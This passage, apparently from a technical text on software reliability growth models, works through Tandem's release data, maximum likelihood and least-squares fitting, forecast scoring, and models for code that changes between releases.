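Two common ways to choose the parameters a and b are maximum likelihood and least squares. In maximum likelihood, the analyst picks the pair that makes the observed weekly counts most probable. In least squares, the analyst measures the vertical gap between each pair's curve and the running total at the end of every week, and picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared gaps.

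For maximum likelihood with weekly data, let yᵢ be the number of new faults in week i, which runs from hour tᵢ₋₁ to hour tᵢ and lasts dᵢ hours. The exponential model predicts an average of a(e^(−btᵢ₋₁) − e^(−btᵢ)) faults for that week. Testers find n faults in T hours altogether. Making the probability of all the weekly counts as large as possible leads to two equations. The first is

a = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

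This makes the curve pass exactly through the last point. The second contains only b:

(1/n) Σ yᵢτᵢ = 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1)

where

τᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ + 1/b − dᵢ/(e^(bdᵢ) − 1)

The quantity τᵢ is the model's average discovery time for faults found in week i. It falls slightly before the middle of the week because the intensity is declining. The left side of the equation is therefore the average discovery time in the data, and the right side is the average that the curve predicts for faults found before T.

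The right side is close to T/2 when b is tiny and gets smaller as b grows, so the equation can have a solution only if the average discovery time is below T/2. This is the same comparison as in the Laplace test. If the average is higher, the likelihood approaches its highest value as b shrinks to zero and a grows without limit, while their product, the starting intensity, stays finite.

*Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability* (Hossain and Dahiya, 1993) gives the exact condition under which the estimates are finite, positive and unique. *Solving maximum likelihood equations for two-parameter software reliability models using grouped data* (Knafl, 1992) shows that fitting several other two-parameter models also reduces to solving one equation in one unknown. It gives lower and upper limits for the solution, so a program can find it by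 repeatedly halving the interval between them. *Solving ML equations for 2-parameter Poisson-process models for ungrouped software-failure data* (Knafl and Morgan, 1996) does the same for exact failure times.

Least squares needs no special equation. With fᵢ as the running total at the end of week i, the analyst minimises

Σ [fᵢ − a(1 − e^(−btᵢ))]²

Wood did this with Solver in Microsoft Excel, and the same method works for the other curves once the formula is replaced.

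Solver can stop at a wrong answer. In week 7 of Release 3, it estimated a total of 5,000 faults when Wood entered test hours and 400 when Wood entered the percentage of planned hours. Changing the units should not affect the best fit, so at least one run must have stopped too early. Wood recommends starting from the previous week's solution or from values that already fit reasonably well.

Wood also tried an older form of least squares that fits the logarithm of each week's discovery rate. Because zero has no logarithm, this method fails if testers find no faults in a week, as it did in the last two weeks of Release 1.

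Maximum likelihood has a stronger theoretical case than least squares. It uses each discovery once, whereas a least-squares fit counts a fault from week 1 in all 20 running totals, so one unusual early week affects every point. But the advantages of maximum likelihood are greatest with large samples, and a program has a limited number of faults. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates do not converge to the true values of a and b, however long testing continues. Endless testing would reveal every fault in this program, but a is the average number of faults across similar programs, which matters little to a manager who only wants to know about this one.

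The total number of faults, N, is harder to estimate than the starting intensity, and Littlewood and Sofer use a graph to explain why. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the intensity plotted against the number of faults found is a straight line that slopes down to zero at N. All the data lie to the left of N, so an analyst can see fairly well where the line starts but has to extend it to find where it ends. A small error in the slope therefore moves the end point a long way.

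The estimated total number of faults can also be much too low. In one data set that Littlewood and Sofer examined, every estimate from the 25th failure onwards equalled the number of faults already found, implying that none remained, yet the program kept failing. To address this, they proposed a Bayesian version of the model, which gives a probability for each possible number of remaining faults instead of a single best value. It predicted reliability better than the original on every data set they compared.

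### Release 1 worked through

The Laplace test has already shown growth in Release 1, so the likelihood equation has a solution. Placing the faults in each week at τᵢ instead of the midpoint lowers the average discovery time from 3,643 to 3,638 hours. The analyst now tries values of b until the curve predicts the same average:

| Trial value of b, per 10,000 hours | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.71 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
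| Predicted average discovery time, hours | 4,180 | 3,794 | 3,640 | 3,435 |
| Implied total number of faults, a | 158 | 129 | 122 | 116 |

The match is at b = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The first equation then gives a total of 100/(1 − e^(−1.71)) = 122 faults, the same figure Wood reports for maximum likelihood. Testers had found 100 faults, so an estimated 22 remain.

Three forecasts follow from these two numbers.

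- The discovery intensity at the end of testing is 22 × 1.71 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3.8 faults per 1,000 hours. At the start it was 21.
- In another 1,000 hours, testers should find 22 × (1 − e^(−0.171)), or about 3.5 faults. This is a little below 3.8 because the intensity keeps falling.
- To reduce the remaining faults from 22 to 10, they would need ln(22/10)/b, or about 4,600 more hours. The last ten weeks of testing took about 4,200 hours, so at that pace it would take another eleven weeks.

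Wood's least-squares fit gives a total of 133 faults, with 33 remaining. With b at about 1.48 × 10⁻⁴, getting down to ten faults would take about 8,100 hours, or 19 weeks. For the same data and formula, the two ways of measuring the fit lead to very different test plans.

The two curves are nevertheless hard to tell apart over the period of testing:

| Hours of testing | 519 | 2,490 | 5,218 | 7,487 | 8,564 | 10,000 |
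|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 16 | 41 | 69 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximum likelihood curve | 10 | 42 | 72 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Least-squares curve | 10 | 41 | 72 | 89 | 96 | 103 |

Both curves are too low in the first week and too steep in the last four. Testers found only two faults in those four weeks, compared with six on the maximum likelihood curve and seven on the least-squares curve. The maximum likelihood curve has to pass through the final point, so the low counts reduced its estimate of total faults from 150 at week 16 to 122 at week 20. The least-squares estimate barely changed, from 134 to 133. The least-squares curve ends three faults above the actual count, so subtracting its final value from the estimated total would leave 30 faults. Wood subtracted the faults actually found, which gives 33.

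In the first year after release, Tandem recorded 34 more faults in Release 1, for a total of 134. The least squares estimate was one fault too low, and the maximum likelihood estimate was 12 too low. Fault discovery seems to have slowed at the end of testing partly because the tests were no longer exposing the faults that remained. An analyst who relied on the maximum likelihood estimate would have planned too little customer support.

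The close match for least squares is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count of 34 includes problem reports not yet analysed at the end of the year, some of which would turn out not to be new faults. Wood expected faults that customers found later to offset these, and had data from some releases to support this.

Customers also tended to find faults in configurations that the testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months. The curve estimates how many more faults the same kind of testing would eventually find. Those may not be the faults that customers encountered, even when the estimate matches the number they found.

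One release is also too little evidence to show which method is better. For Release 3, least squares gave a total of 84 and maximum likelihood gave 78, and the true figure was 81. Wood chose least squares because it was the easiest to apply and its estimates were slightly steadier from week to week and slightly closer to what customers found.

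## How uncertain the estimate of remaining faults is

The two estimates for Release 1, 22 and 33 remaining faults, came from the same formula. Other formulas fit the same 20 weeks equally well and give totals that lie much further apart. The logarithmic curve, for example, fits Release 1 best by least squares at about

m(t) = 75 ln(1 + 0.3t)

with t in thousands of hours. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the weekly totals is 2.5 faults, compared with 2.8 for the exponential curve with a total of 133. The two curves are never more than about one and a half faults apart during the 10,000 hours of testing, but they separate afterwards:

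| Further hours of testing | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further faults on the exponential curve | 4 | 23 | 30 |
| Further faults on the logarithmic curve | 5 | 42 | 160 |

The logarithmic curve fits best, but it sets no limit on the total number of faults, so it gives no estimate of how many remain. Tandem recorded 34 more faults in the first year of use, but nobody knows how many hours of testing that year was equivalent to, so the count doesn't settle which curve is right.

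### Faults that barely affect the curve

Suppose Release 1 also contained 500 obscure faults, each with a detection rate of one in ten million per hour. In 10,000 hours, testers would on average find 500 × (1 − e^(−0.001)), or about half a fault, and would probably find none. The test record would then look the same, even though the true total would be several times higher.

Fifty faults with a rate of one in a million would also add about half a find, and so would five faults with a rate of one in 100,000. The record therefore gives some information about the combined rate of the rare faults, but almost none about how many there are. If a thousand customers ran the program day and night for the first year after release, and used it as the testers did, they would find nearly 300 of the 500 obscure faults, but only five faults if the rare ones were the five with a rate of one in 100,000.

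Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, put this problem in a general form. In Miller's models, each fault i has its own detection rate, λᵢ, and turns up independently of the others after an exponentially distributed wait. "Order statistics" refers to the fact that testers see these waits in order, shortest first. The expected number of faults found by time t is

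M(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt))

and the discovery intensity is Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt). The models of Jelinski and Moranda, Goel and Okumoto, Littlewood, and Musa and Okumoto all turn out to be special cases, which differ mainly in the pattern they assume for the rates. An analyst who picks a curve is therefore making an assumption about the faults that nobody has found yet.

If someone knew M(t) exactly for all time, only one set of fault rates would fit it. But a company stops testing at some point, and it sees only one history, with random scatter in it. Researchers have got round the scatter by restoring a program's original faults and debugging it again from the start, up to 50 times in one set of experiments, which let them estimate the rate of each fault separately.

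Some differences between models can't be detected from a single history, such as whether the total number of faults is fixed, as in Jelinski and Moranda's model, or only its average is, as in Goel and Okumoto's. Once we know how many faults testers have found, the two models give the same probabilities for when they found them, so Miller concludes that no test on one history can tell the models apart. They can still give different estimates because their likelihood formulas differ.

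The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the total number of faults is finite. Miller combines several of the models into one family with a shape parameter, α. If α is above zero, the expected number of faults is finite, as in Littlewood's model. If α is zero, the family becomes the logarithmic model, and the expected number is infinite, as it is for any α below zero. The curves change smoothly as α passes through zero, so data from a limited period cannot show which side of zero α is on. Miller notes that the logarithmic model may even fit data from a program with finitely many faults better than the correct model does.

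All of this assumes perfect repair and steady use, which *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) describes as one possible best case. Miller simulated a program with a known, constant average rate of one failure every two units of time, with no reliability growth. Over the first 100 units, the straight line t/2 and the logarithmic curve 47 log(1 + 0.01t)/log 2 are at most three faults apart, which is less than the scatter in the data. Over the next 100 units, the line predicts 50 faults and the curve about 27.

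As a remedy, Miller proposed using information from outside the program's own failure record. If most programs of a certain type had the same pattern of detection rates, an analyst could rule out many of the curves in advance. In the repeated debugging experiments, the rates often formed a geometric pattern, with each rate a fixed fraction of the one before. In data from IBM, the number of faults with a given rate was instead proportional to an inverse power of that rate. Miller hoped that measurements of the code might show which pattern to expect, but doubted that one pattern would hold for all software.

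### Nine formulas for one release

Wood fitted nine formulas to the Release 1 data by least squares. The table shows the estimated totals from four of them at different points in testing.

| Release 1 | Week 10 | Week 14 | Week 17 | Week 20 | Remaining at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found so far | 75 | 93 | 99 | 100 | |
| Delayed S-shaped | 71 | 91 | 99 | 102 | 2 |
| Exponential | 98 | 129 | 139 | 133 | 33 |
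| Logarithmic | 140 | 161 | 166 | 160 | 60 |
| Littlewood | 757 | 735 | 631 | 462 | 362 |

The true total was 134 faults, with 34 remaining. Three other formulas gave final totals of 111, 112 and 213, and the last two formulas gave the same results as the exponential curve.

The estimates of the total differ by a factor of four or five, but the estimates of remaining faults run from 2 to 362. Every total includes the 100 faults already found, which makes the models' predictions look more alike than they are. A manager who believed the delayed S-shaped curve would have shipped at once with almost no support staff, while one who believed Littlewood's model might have cancelled the release.

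The delayed S-shaped curve was already clearly wrong in weeks 10 and 14, when its estimated total was lower than the number of faults found by then. The other three have no such obvious flaw. The logarithmic curve never levels off, so its figure of 160 depends on the chosen cut-off, and a later one would have given a higher number. Wood used the point where the exponential curve would have reached 90% of its remaining faults, about 25,000 hours.

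Wood concluded that the exponential model was significantly better than the others for Tandem's data. That conclusion relied partly on how many faults customers later found, which a manager at week 20 cannot know. It may help in choosing a model for a later release of the same product, if testing and use stay much the same.

### Estimates that change from week to week

Wood's two estimates of the total number of faults for week 7 of Release 3, 5,000 and 400, came from nearly the same curve. Testers had found 48 faults in 2,818 hours, at an almost constant rate. Two exponential curves that both reach 48 faults at that point, one with a total of 400 and the other with 5,000, are always less than one fault apart in the preceding weeks. The estimates for the next five weeks were 163, 107, 93, 87 and 84, approaching the true total of 81.

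Wood's rules of thumb are that the estimated total number of faults should change by no more than 10% from one week to the next, and that an analyst should not expect this stability until about 60% of the way through testing. Wood notes that nobody will believe an estimate of remaining faults that is 50 one week and 200 the next.

However, a 10% limit on changes in the total allows large changes in the number of remaining faults. The maximum likelihood total for Release 1 fell from 150 to 122 over the last four weeks, but it never changed by more than 7% in a week, so it passed the test every time. Over the same period, the estimate of remaining faults dropped from 52 to 22.

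A steady estimate can also be wrong. From week 10 of Release 2, the estimated total never changed by more than 7% in a week, and it stayed between 178 and 184 for the last seven weeks of testing. The final estimate was 64 remaining faults, but customers reported eight. Wood attributes the difference to Release 2 being a preliminary version that very few customers used. Eight may therefore be too low a count of the remaining faults, but the estimate still failed to predict how many Tandem would have to deal with.

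The 60% rule is difficult to apply because nobody knows when testing is 60% complete until someone decides when it will end. If managers extend testing because the estimate is high, the 60% point moves later. The rule also failed for Release 3, where the estimate was still twice the true total after 71% of the test hours. Wood suspected this was because the release had fewer faults to learn from.

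### Intervals

A 90% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would include the true total number of faults in nine out of ten similar projects, if the model is correct. For maximum likelihood, Wood first calculated an interval for the detection rate, b, and then converted its ends into totals. The resulting interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, because a slightly lower detection rate implies many more hidden faults.

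Wood's most successful forecast was for Release 4. At the end of testing, with 42 faults found, least squares estimated a total of 52, or ten remaining, and nine turned up in the first year. The estimate had stayed between 44 and 52 for the last eight weeks of testing. On the same data, maximum likelihood estimated a total of 62, or 20 remaining. Its 90% interval for the total ran from 51 to 106, which means 9 to 64 remaining faults, so the nine found in the first year were at the bottom of the range.

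Wood calculated several other intervals for the same release:

| Release 4, end of testing | Estimated total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 62 | 51 to 106 |
| Least squares, errors assumed independent | 52 | 48 to 56 |
| Least squares, total assumed to have Poisson scatter | 52 | 40 to 64 |

The range from 48 to 56 includes the true total of 51, but it is too narrow. The method treats the errors in the weekly running totals as independent, even though each total contains all the earlier ones. In weeks 12 and 13, the method's upper limit was 50, below the true total. The Poisson method allows a total of 40 even though testers have already found 42. The older, logarithmic form of least squares estimated a total of 325 in week 18, with an interval from −3,196 to 3,846.

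Wood considered the maximum likelihood intervals the most credible, although they were also wide. In Wood's experience, a 90% interval is often more than twice as wide as the predicted number of remaining faults.

Wood's formula, applied to the published figures for Release 4, gives an interval from about 48 to 209, which is wider than the one Wood reported. The width of a maximum likelihood interval depends on the real number of faults, and Wood published only scaled counts. Wood's narrower interval probably means that Tandem found more faults than the 42 in the scaled data.

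Even a well-calculated interval leaves out uncertainty about which model is right. The interval for an exponential curve shows how much the estimated total number of faults could vary if the exponential model were true. It doesn't allow for the possibility that Littlewood's model is right instead, so the real uncertainty is larger than any of these ranges.

### The fitted curve and the real process

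*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) separates three claims that analysts tend to treat as one. The first is that the model is mathematically valid, for example that its detection rate never becomes negative. The second is that the fitted curve has a certain shape over a stated period, and the third is that the real discovery process has that shape.

Huynh illustrates the difference with a published history of 46 failures over 21 days. A curve fitted to the first 14 days bends upwards throughout that period, which means that discovery is still speeding up. If we extend the same curve to day 21, discovery starts to slow down halfway through day 15. The data used for the fit end before then, so they cannot show that the real process slowed down.

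Software can check the first two claims. Huynh wrote a program that certifies the shape of a fitted curve, and a separate program can verify the certificate. In the main test, Huynh's program certified 169 of 174 valid cases and gave no answer for the other five. Every certified answer agreed with an independent calculation.

The claim about the real process was much harder to support. Huynh simulated 1,000 failure histories from known curves, many of them difficult cases, such as a curve that starts to slow down right at the end of the observed period. For each history, the procedure fitted a curve, simulated 100 new histories from it and refitted the model to each. It used the spread of these fits to list every number of bends (changes between speeding up and slowing down) that was consistent with the data.

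In 500 of the histories, the list contained every number of bends the model allowed, so the procedure did not narrow down the answer. In another 200, where the true curve bent right at the edge of the period, it gave a single answer 22 times, and 11 of those were wrong. Huynh warns that reporting this as 11 errors in 1,000 histories would hide the problem, since anyone who acted on a single answer in those 200 cases would have been wrong half the time.

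Huynh tested only one procedure and does not claim that others would fail in the same way. The answers also concern bends in the curve rather than the total number of faults. But an estimate of the total depends on how far discovery has slowed, so it seems unlikely to be reliable when the data do not show whether the slowdown has begun.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting past data, because an analyst can adjust the model's parameters to fit the past but has to make forecasts before seeing the result. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) observes that different models can give very different answers for the same program. It offers ways to find out which predictions to trust for a particular program, rather than trying to identify a model that is best in general.

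In one-step-ahead prediction, the analyst fits the model to the data so far, forecasts the next result, waits for it, and then repeats the process with the new data included. The Tandem data allow a version of this with weekly counts. At the end of week 10 of Release 1, testers had found 75 faults in 5,823 hours, and maximum likelihood gave a total of 113. That left 38 faults, with a detection rate of 1.87 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Testing ran for 716 hours in week 11, so each remaining fault had a 12.5% chance of turning up, and the forecast was 38 × 0.125, or 4.8 faults. Testers found six. The next nine weeks work the same way:

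| Release 1, week | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated total, one week before | 113 | 122 | 134 | 144 | 146 | 148 | 150 | 142 | 133 | 126 |
| Forecast of new faults | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| New faults found | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts add up to about 26 faults, and testers found 25, so there was almost no bias overall. But the forecasts were too low while testers were finding faults quickly and too high once discovery had slowed down. The first five add up to 16 faults, when testers found 21, and the last five add up to 10, when testers found four.

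#### The u-plot

When an analyst knows the exact time of each discovery, the usual check for bias is the u-plot. The model gives a probability distribution for the wait until the next fault, and u is the probability it gave to a wait no longer than the actual one. If the model predicts an exponentially distributed wait averaging ten hours, and the next fault turns up after three, then u = 1 − e^(−0.3) = 0.26.

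If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of them are below 0.2. If two-fifths are below 0.2, faults are turning up sooner than forecast and the model overestimates the software's reliability. The analyst sorts the values of u, plots the proportion that lie below each value, and measures how far the line departs from the diagonal.

The u-plot does not show the order of the forecasts, so early forecasts that are too low can offset later ones that are too high, as nearly happened for Release 1. An analyst should therefore also check whether the values of u drift over time.

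#### Prequential likelihood

Prequential likelihood (from "predictive" and "sequential") compares two forecasting methods. For each method, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities its forecasts gave to what actually happened. The method with the larger product has the better record. A method scores badly if its forecasts are biased or jump about too much.

We can compare the exponential curve with a much simpler rule, which predicts that testers will find faults at the same rate per hour next week as this week. For weeks 11 to 20 of Release 1, if the weekly counts have Poisson scatter, the product of the probabilities given to the observed counts is about 23 times as large for the simple rule as for the exponential curve. The exact ratio depends on the real fault counts, but scaling the counts doesn't change which method predicts better.

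After a week without discoveries, the simple rule forecasts no discoveries. This is a serious weakness, because a single new fault in week 20 would have reduced the rule's product to zero. The comparison still shows that a method can forecast well without estimating the total number of faults, so good short-range forecasts are weak evidence that a model's total is right.

#### Recalibration

Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, also found that models disagreed markedly on real data, and showed that an analyst can sometimes improve a model's forecasts by correcting them for its past errors. Brocklehurst and others developed this method, called recalibration, in 1990. If 40% of the past values of u were below 0.2, then the next time the model gives a 20% probability that a fault will turn up within a certain time, the analyst changes it to 40%. The analyst uses the rest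 of the u-plot to correct other probabilities in the same way.

Recalibration works only if the forecast errors stay the same. At the end of week 15 of Release 1, the previous five forecasts had been too low by about a quarter. An analyst who raised the later forecasts to match would have predicted about 13 faults for the last five weeks instead of 10, but testers found only four.

### Forecasts for the next few weeks

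Over the ten weeks in the Release 1 table, the estimated total rose from 113 to 150 and fell back to 126, yet every weekly forecast was off by less than two faults. A short-term forecast depends mainly on the current discovery intensity, which recent weeks of testing measure fairly directly. When the fitted total is too high, the fitted detection rate is too low, and the two errors largely cancel when multiplied together. They stop cancelling in longer-term forecasts, because a high total implies a long tail of later discoveries.

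The best defence of growth models is that a test manager can use the forecast to decide how many programmers to keep available for repairs next week without believing the estimated total number of faults. Miller thinks that even imprecise estimates from models with incorrect assumptions can be useful to managers, as long as the software is only moderately reliable and testers have seen a fair number of failures.

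The longer testing has lasted, the further ahead the forecasts remain useful. For Release 1, the exponential and logarithmic curves differed by about one fault over the next 1,000 hours, a tenth of the testing time so far. Over the next 10,000 hours, they differed by 19 faults. A thousand customers running the program around the clock would accumulate 10,000 hours of use in ten hours.

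## Forecasting faults when every upgrade adds and changes code

A growth curve levels off because testers use up a fixed stock of faults. If programmers add code with every upgrade, they refill the stock, and the curve of faults found may climb at the same pace for years. Forecasting then starts from a simple balance:

faults present in the next cycle = faults that survived the last cycle + faults from new code and faulty repairs

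Suppose every upgrade of the hotel's booking program brings in ten new faults, and testers and users find 30% of the faults present before the next upgrade arrives. After enough upgrades, they find exactly as many faults per cycle as each upgrade brings in. The same happens if they find only 10%, but with a much larger stock:

| | 30% found per cycle | 10% found per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Faults present at the start of a cycle | 33 | 100 |
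| Found during the cycle | 10 | 10 |
| Remaining at the end | 23 | 90 |

If each upgrade adds I faults and people find a share p of those present, the number remaining after each cycle settles at I(1 − p)/p. A steady count of ten finds per upgrade is therefore good evidence that each upgrade adds about ten faults, but little evidence of how many remain, since that also depends on p.

A pause in development would show which of the two cases applies. Over three cycles without new code, people would find about 7, 5 and 3 faults if they find 30% of the remaining faults each time, and 9, 8 and 7 if they find 10%. Tracing each fault to the upgrade that introduced it would also help, because the newest upgrade accounts for three of the ten faults found in the first case and only one in the second. But few teams stop adding features for that long, and Wood considered it very difficult to establish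 when a programmer had made a mistake. Earlier searches missed the old faults, so they are probably harder to find than new ones, which would mean that more faults remain than this calculation suggests.

Faulty repairs increase the inflow of faults. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, the balance shifts to about 11 faults found per cycle, with 27 remaining in the first case and 101 in the second. If half of all repairs introduce one, the number found rises to 20, with 57 and 190 remaining. At one new fault per repair, there is no balance, and the stock grows with every upgrade. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 1998) describes a similar old idea, that a large system becomes unmanageable once each change causes, on average, one more fault.

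### A new curve for each release

The easiest method is to fit the model again for each release, as Wood did at first. The fitted total then includes both old and new faults, so there is no need to estimate how many the upgrade added. But each forecast has to wait for data from its own release. By Wood's rule of thumb, estimates stabilize about 60% of the way through testing, which falls in the second week on a fortnightly schedule.

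These are Tandem's results for the four releases, with a combined forecast for Releases 2 and 3 in the last column:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 3 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of remaining faults | 33 | 64 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| Faults that appeared within a year | 34 | 8 | 20 | 9 | 28 |

Three of the four separate forecasts were close. Few faults came to light in Release 2, partly because so few customers ran it and partly because its faults could also turn up in Release 3. Release 3 was nearly the same program, with some new functions and better performance. Its testing began in week 17 of the 19 weeks of testing on Release 2, so faults that testers had missed in Release 2 were probably still there for the testers of Release 3 to find.

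If the forecast of 64 was right and customers met eight of those faults, the other 56 passed into Release 3 and would make up more than two-thirds of the 81 faults eventually found there. Adding the two forecasts, 64 and 23, would then count many of the same faults twice. Nobody can check from Tandem's records how many faults carried over, because staff filed each fault against the release they were testing.

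### New code in the middle of testing

Wood therefore treated Releases 2 and 3 as one long test, with a large batch of new code added at about 9,700 hours. John Musa's textbook gives a method for converting the record of such a test into the one testers would have produced if all the code had been there from the start.

The analyst fits one exponential curve, with total a₁ and detection rate b₁, to the D₁ faults found before the new code arrived at time T₁. The analyst then resets the fault count and the clock to zero and fits a second curve, with total a₂ and detection rate b₂, to the later faults. Because a₂ includes both the old faults still hidden at T₁ and those in the new code, the whole program would have had A = D₁ + a₂ faults if all its code had been present from the start.

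With more faults in the program, testers would have found the early ones sooner. A fault found at time tᵢ moves to

τᵢ = −(1/b₂) ln[1 − a₁(1 − e^(−b₁tᵢ))/A]

The analyst moves the times of all later faults earlier by the same amount, T₁ minus the time it would have taken to find the first D₁ faults. The analyst then fits a single curve to the converted times.

Readers can try this on the Tandem data by adding the hours and faults of the two releases week by week. Testers found 114 faults in the first 9,712 hours and 67 in the next 5,613, which form the second stage. A least-squares fit to that stage gives a₂ ≈ 116 and b₂ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so A ≈ 114 + 116 = 230. If Release 3's code had been present from the start of testing, the first 114 faults would have taken about 4,300 hours to find.

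The formula printed in Wood's report has a₂ in place of A. With these figures, that would lengthen the 9,712 hours to about 25,000, although the conversion should shorten them.

The total of 230 leaves 49 faults beyond the 181 that testers had found. Wood reports a total of 214, which leaves 33, closer to the 28 that turned up. The two totals fit the data almost equally well. A second-stage curve with a₂ = 100, which matches Wood's total, is typically off by 2.8 faults from the weekly figures, compared with 2.7 for the best-fitting curve. Either forecast is much better than the sum of the separate ones, but the combined forecast could easily have been 50% higher.

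Wood decided to combine the releases while testing was still under way, so the good result does not come from hindsight. But Wood modified the method or the data for three of the four releases and concluded that no single method seemed able to handle them all. The two-stage method also depends on someone noticing one clear date on which a lot of code arrived, so it is a poor fit for a team that adds a little every day.

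### One curve for each feature

Teams that release every two weeks can treat the program as a set of small pieces, each with its own growth curve. Van Driel, Bikker and colleagues (2020), in *Software Reliability for Agile Testing*, did this for the lighting company Signify, whose programmers worked in two-week periods called sprints. An earlier attempt at Signify to fit Goel and Okumoto's curve had mostly failed to produce an answer.

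In their model, feature f contains a_f faults, each with detection rate b_f, and testing of the feature starts at time s_f, when programmers finish it. The expected number of faults found by time t is the sum of the separate curves:

m(t) = Σ a_f(1 − e^(−b_f(t − s_f)))

The sum includes only the features finished before t. Each new feature adds its own curve when it is finished, so the total can climb steadily while every individual curve flattens.

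To use the model, someone has to label every fault with the feature it belongs to. These labels also show how many of the most recently found faults come from the newest code, which was the information missing from the hotel example. The model assumes that testers spend the same effort on an old feature after new ones arrive, and that each fault belongs to one feature. It therefore leaves out faults that arise from interactions between two features, although van Driel and colleagues acknowledge that some should be expected.

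The model was tried on 1,793 bugs from 15 branches of the Firefox browser, with each branch treated as a feature, and on 270 faults from a lighting system Signify developed over 40 sprints. It forecast 1.5 more faults in the lighting system over the next ten sprints. That forecast holds only if programmers add no new features, which is rarely true of a team working in sprints. To forecast faults in the next upgrade, the analyst must also estimate the faults in features that do not exist yet.

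van Driel, Bikker and Tijink (2021), in *Prediction of software reliability*, applied the model to eight lighting projects with about 10,000 reports. Their forecasts of serious faults over the next ten sprints ranged from 0.8 ± 2.2 to 19.3 ± 9.7. They label the second number a standard deviation, but added to the average it gives a whole number in almost every case, so it is probably the distance to an upper limit on the count. They report that faults seen in actual use fell by 40% after the company introduced the tool. Other changes at the company could have contributed, and they had yet to compare the forecasts with faults from the field.

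### Models that carry faults over

Other researchers include the leftover faults in the equation for the next release. In the simplest version, as in the balance at the start of this section, the new release's total faults are those left from the old release plus those the new features introduced.

Zhu and Pham (2017), in *A multi-release software reliability modeling for open source software*, use a more complicated rule. They write a for the faults left over from the previous release and b for those from new features, and assume that

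m′(t) = d[a − m(t)][b − m(t)]m(t)

where d sets the speed of discovery. They reason that finding a new fault depends on having already found related faults of both kinds. Because of the last factor, m(t), discovery cannot begin at all unless some faults are known at the start.

Because of the two brackets, discovery always stops when the number of faults found reaches the smaller of a and b. If 20 faults are left over and new features bring 50, the discovery rate reaches zero when testers have found 20, even though 50 of the 70 faults are still in the program. An analyst who takes the flattening curve as a sign that few faults remain could be badly wrong.

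Zhu and Pham tested the model on the second releases of two open-source projects, Juddi and Apache 2.0. Their curve fitted better than the single-release models on every measure for Juddi and on all but one for Apache. But they estimated a from the second release's own data, without using what the first release had shown about the number of faults left over. They also made no forecasts and measured only how closely the curves matched past data, which is weak evidence, as the nine curves fitted to Tandem's Release 1 showed.

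### Counting changed lines

If most new faults come from new code, an analyst can measure the code as it arrives. Dalal and McIntosh (1994) did this in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, using a system tested at Bellcore, a research company for the American telephone industry. The system had about seven million lines, of which about 400,000 were new or changed, and programmers updated the version under test every night.

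According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), which reprints the data, the staff recorded three numbers on each of 198 days: faults found, lines added or changed, and the time testers had spent. The model is the balance again, worked out daily. If Rᵢ faults are present on day i, testers spend Δᵢ staff-days searching, and programmers then add or change Cᵢ lines, the expected number on the next day is

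Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢe^(−bΔᵢ) + qCᵢ

Here b is the detection rate and q is the number of new faults per changed line. The model has one more parameter, the number of faults present when testing started.

The estimates were 41 faults at the start, b = 0.002 per staff-day, and about 25 new faults per 10,000 lines. The printed value of q, 0.025, is ten times that last rate and must be an error, since it would imply more than 8,000 faults. A q of 0.0028 reproduces the published final estimate well. The bottom row of this table uses that value, with the changes spread evenly over each period.

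| Staff-days of testing | 0–200 | 200–397 | 397–606 | 606–807 | 807–997 | 997–1,198 | 1,198–1,337 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed lines, thousands | 207 | 62 | 41 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Faults found | 93 | 207 | 180 | 156 | 113 | 85 | 36 |
| Found per staff-day | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Estimated faults remaining at the end | 505 | 484 | 413 | 303 | 226 | 158 | 143 |

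For the first 400 staff-days, testers found faults at an increasing rate. An ordinary exponential curve could not have produced an estimate at that point. The changed lines account for the rise, because most of the new code arrived in the first 200 staff-days and testers needed time to work through it.

By the end of testing, 870 faults had been found and an estimated 145 remained. The discovery rate provides a rough check on that estimate. With a detection rate of 0.002, 145 faults should yield 0.29 finds per staff-day, close to the 0.26 testers were finding. As with other growth curves, this agreement supports the product of the fault count and the detection rate more than the count itself.

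The National Research Council thought the fit was very good but noted that proper validation needs new data. It concluded that testing had removed about 21 of every 25 faults. It also concluded that 25 faults per 10,000 lines was perhaps too many for code entering the final test, so the company might do better to improve the code before that test. Dalal and McIntosh also used the estimates to judge when further testing would cost more than it saved.

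### Upgrades that have no reports yet

The same numbers can be used to forecast faults before testing begins. Suppose the Bellcore team ended testing with 145 faults remaining and then added 100,000 changed lines for the next release. At 28 faults per 10,000 lines, those lines would add 280 faults, for a total of 425. If the detection rate stayed at 0.002 per staff-day, the first 100 staff-days of testing should reveal 425 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 77 faults.

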